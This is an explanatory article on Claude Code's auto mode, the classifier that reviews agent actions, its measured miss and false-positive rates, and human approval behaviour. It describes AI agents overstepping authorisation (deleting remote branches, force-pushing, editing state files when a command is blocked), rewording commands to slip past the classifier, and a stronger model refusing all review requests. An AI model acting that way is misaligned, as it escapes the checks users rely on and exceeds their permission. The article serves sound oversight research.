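Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command and file change. They approved 93% of these prompts, and some turned the prompts off. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative in which a classifier reviews the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode by default from 14 August. In recent versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode on nearly every plan.

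### Two checks before a command runs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three groups of actions:

- Reading and searching files changes nothing, so Claude Code allows it.
- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because developers can review them afterwards in their version control system, which records every change to the code.
- Almost everything else, including web requests and commands to the operating system, goes to the classifier.

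The classifier is a Claude model with special instructions, at first Sonnet 4.6 and now usually Sonnet 5. In the first stage, it answers only "block" or "allow", with instructions to err towards blocking. Most actions pass. If it answers "block", the model gets the same material in a second stage, with instructions to reason carefully before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to approve an action it should block. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a file or web page could contain hidden instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching "overeager" actions, which serve the user's goal but go beyond what the user authorised. The drawback of removing them is that if a command cancels job "abc123", the classifier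 may be unable to tell whether Claude looked up that name or made it up.

### An agent that misreads "clean up old branches"

Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction. A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Local branches are on the developer's own computer, while remote ones are on a server that colleagues share. Suppose a developer writes "clean up old branches" and means only the local ones:

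1. Claude lists the remote branches. This changes nothing, so Claude Code allows it.
2. Claude writes a command to delete every remote branch whose name matches a pattern. Claude Code sends the command to the classifier before running it.
3. The first stage flags the command.
4. The second stage compares the command with the developer's message. The message is vague and does not mention remote branches, so the classifier blocks the command.
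5. Claude receives the refusal, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or list the remote ones and ask.
6. If the developer does want to delete remote branches, they can name them in the next message, which can clear the block.

Anthropic's configuration guide gives a similar example. Asking Claude Code to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. A few rules apply whatever the user asks. For example, auto mode is designed never to send private code or passwords to an outside service, so the user would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

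Because Claude continues after a block, a false positive usually means one more attempt. In most sessions, the message Claude receives now contains only the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". In Ray and Goyal's text adventures, retries improved most when the message listed valid commands. Telling Claude what it may do instead could therefore help it recover.

An agent that finds another route to the same result may also be ignoring the user's refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that a user who refuses an action may object to its purpose rather than to the particular command.

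### Error rates and a sample of 52

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the launch. The real actions came from its own employees' sessions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

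The second stage cuts wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40 in 10,000. In a session with 200 harmless actions, the chance of at least one being wrongly blocked falls from nearly 100% to 55%, if errors are independent. But the second stage also clears some dangerous actions. It lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught, according to the formula for checks in sequence.

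The 17% corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, which is too few for a precise estimate. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a rate p measured on n cases:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the interval for the true miss rate runs from 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic data leaks is narrower, from 4.4% to 7.3%, because there were 1,000 attempts. Halving the width of the first interval would take about four times as many cases.

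The interval accounts for chance but not for how Anthropic chose the cases. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user wrote "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

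### When the request leaves out the limits

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on deliberately ambiguous tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to do things such as cancel jobs and delete old files, without making the limits clear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 160 of them reached the classifier. Among those, the classifier missed 70.3% of the actions that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

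The other 93 actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited a file that recorded the system's state, with much the same effect. Counting these edits, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between this figure and Anthropic's 17% to the different kind of task.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated these tasks with newer software. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 actions that exceeded what was permitted and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. OpenAI's Codex missed 78 of 84 and a third agent, Qwen Code, missed 28 of 35, although each agent's checker judged a different set of actions. In two more checks of the same 24 actions, Claude Code's classifier missed 10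 and then 16, so its verdict on the same action can change.

The main cause was missing information. Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so a classifier could not enforce them. For example, one request was to delete old files from certain tickets, but it did not mention that the user could delete only their own files.

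Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to state the limits. On the same actions, the miss rate of Claude Code's classifier fell from 67% to 8%, and its false positive rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an action that exceeded the limits. The researchers wrote the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so real users would probably state their limits less completely.

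The classifier can also lack information about what a command will do. In an example from Wu, Chen and colleagues, the command "make clean" deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the contents of a separate file. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and reports the effects to a language model, which then decides whether to keep the result.

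Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code. Both setups used an OpenAI model to make the decision, so 62.7% is not the error rate of the product Anthropic sells. Caper has to block network access during a trial run because it cannot undo anything that leaves the isolated copy.

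Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a security researcher has also found ways past auto mode in small tests since it became the default.

### Three blocks, then a person

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve the action. If the user approves, auto mode resumes.

This limits how many times an agent can reword a dangerous command to try to get it through. The risk grows with each attempt, as it does with Fable 5's classifier. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 43% within three attempts and 84% within ten. However, the attempts aren't fully independent, because the classifier will often reject similar commands for the same reason.

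Random false positives should rarely reach either limit. At a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 actions to produce 20 of them, and the chance that three given actions in a row are all wrongly blocked is about 1 in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest that the agent keeps attempting what was blocked or that the classifier lacks a relevant fact, such as which servers belong to the company. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the usual cause is missing information about the user's systems.

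When auto mode launched, Claude Code ended a run that reached the limit with nobody present. Anthropic has since changed this so that Claude keeps working, though the blocked action still does not run. An overnight job can continue after a few false positives, but the agent can also keep trying after the third block. Developers who want the run to stop can have Claude Code notify their software of each block and end the run after a set number.

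Auto mode fails closed, meaning Claude Code blocks an action if the classifier gives no usable verdict. This can make a faulty classifier look safe. When Yang and colleagues replaced the usual classifier model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24. But Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests to carry out the second stage, and Claude Code treated every refusal as a block. False positives rose from 23 to 134 on 224 permitted actions from other tasks.

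### How often people noticed a dangerous command

Anthropic's August announcement reports a study with 1,053 paid testers. A research company recruited the testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

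| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

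The difference is too large, across more than 1,000 cases, to be explained by chance. But the testers had no code of their own at risk, and they may have trusted the test environment to be harmless. People responsible for a company's database would probably be more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's worst results come from ordinary commands that exceed an unstated limit. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this study, so their false positive rates are unknown.

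Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves. If they tended to use manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both checks worked equally well.

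### Whether a person is a safe last resort

By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone does not show that they were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one prompt in 100 were dangerous. The study is stronger evidence because every tester saw a command that they should have refused.

It also shows how a human fallback could reverse most of the classifier's blocks. Of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, testers had approved 800. If testers had made the final decision on each blocked command, only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13%) would have been stopped.

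The actual fallback should do better than this because its prompt is rarer than an ordinary permission prompt, and the repeated blocks that trigger it give users a reason to be suspicious. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on calibrating guardrails for tired reviewers, treats human attention as a limited resource that every routine prompt uses up. Auto mode saves some of that attention by removing most prompts. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do read some requests closely, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous. Anthropic's study did not test the fallback directly by measuring how often people approve dangerous commands after three blocks.

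The person doesn't protect against actions that the classifier misses, because Claude Code runs them without asking. Asking about every action would have added little protection in the study, where testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

Experience with code does not seem to stop people from approving actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action this way. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The share was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who did not. The figures are self-reported, and the sample does not represent all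 developers.

Part of the problem is that the prompts show a command but not its effects, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the file contains run. A report of the command's effects, like Caper's, could help a person as well as a model, though Wu, Chen and colleagues tested it only with models.

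Anthropic recommends that users still review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on. In one study, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they were approving a long series of mostly routine prompts. Someone who knows the system and carefully reviews a small number of important changes could do much better, although Anthropic gives no measurements of this.

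Some customers use auto mode for part of their work and check other actions themselves. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode and checking each tool call by hand when a session can change production systems. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all coding but reviews any comments on colleagues' code before Claude sends them.

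Developers can also stay in auto mode and add rules that require approval for particular commands, such as those that send code to a shared server. These rules run before the classifier, so the developer gets a prompt even if the classifier would have allowed the command. But a rule that matches commands starting with "git push" will miss the same command written another way. For actions that should never happen, Anthropic recommends a rule that blocks them, whatever the user or the classifier would decide.

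A person can help most before the agent chooses a command, by explaining what the request covers. In the survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of pausing to ask. Asking "Do you mean the remote branches too?" would interrupt the developer once but give both Claude and the classifier the limit missing from the request.
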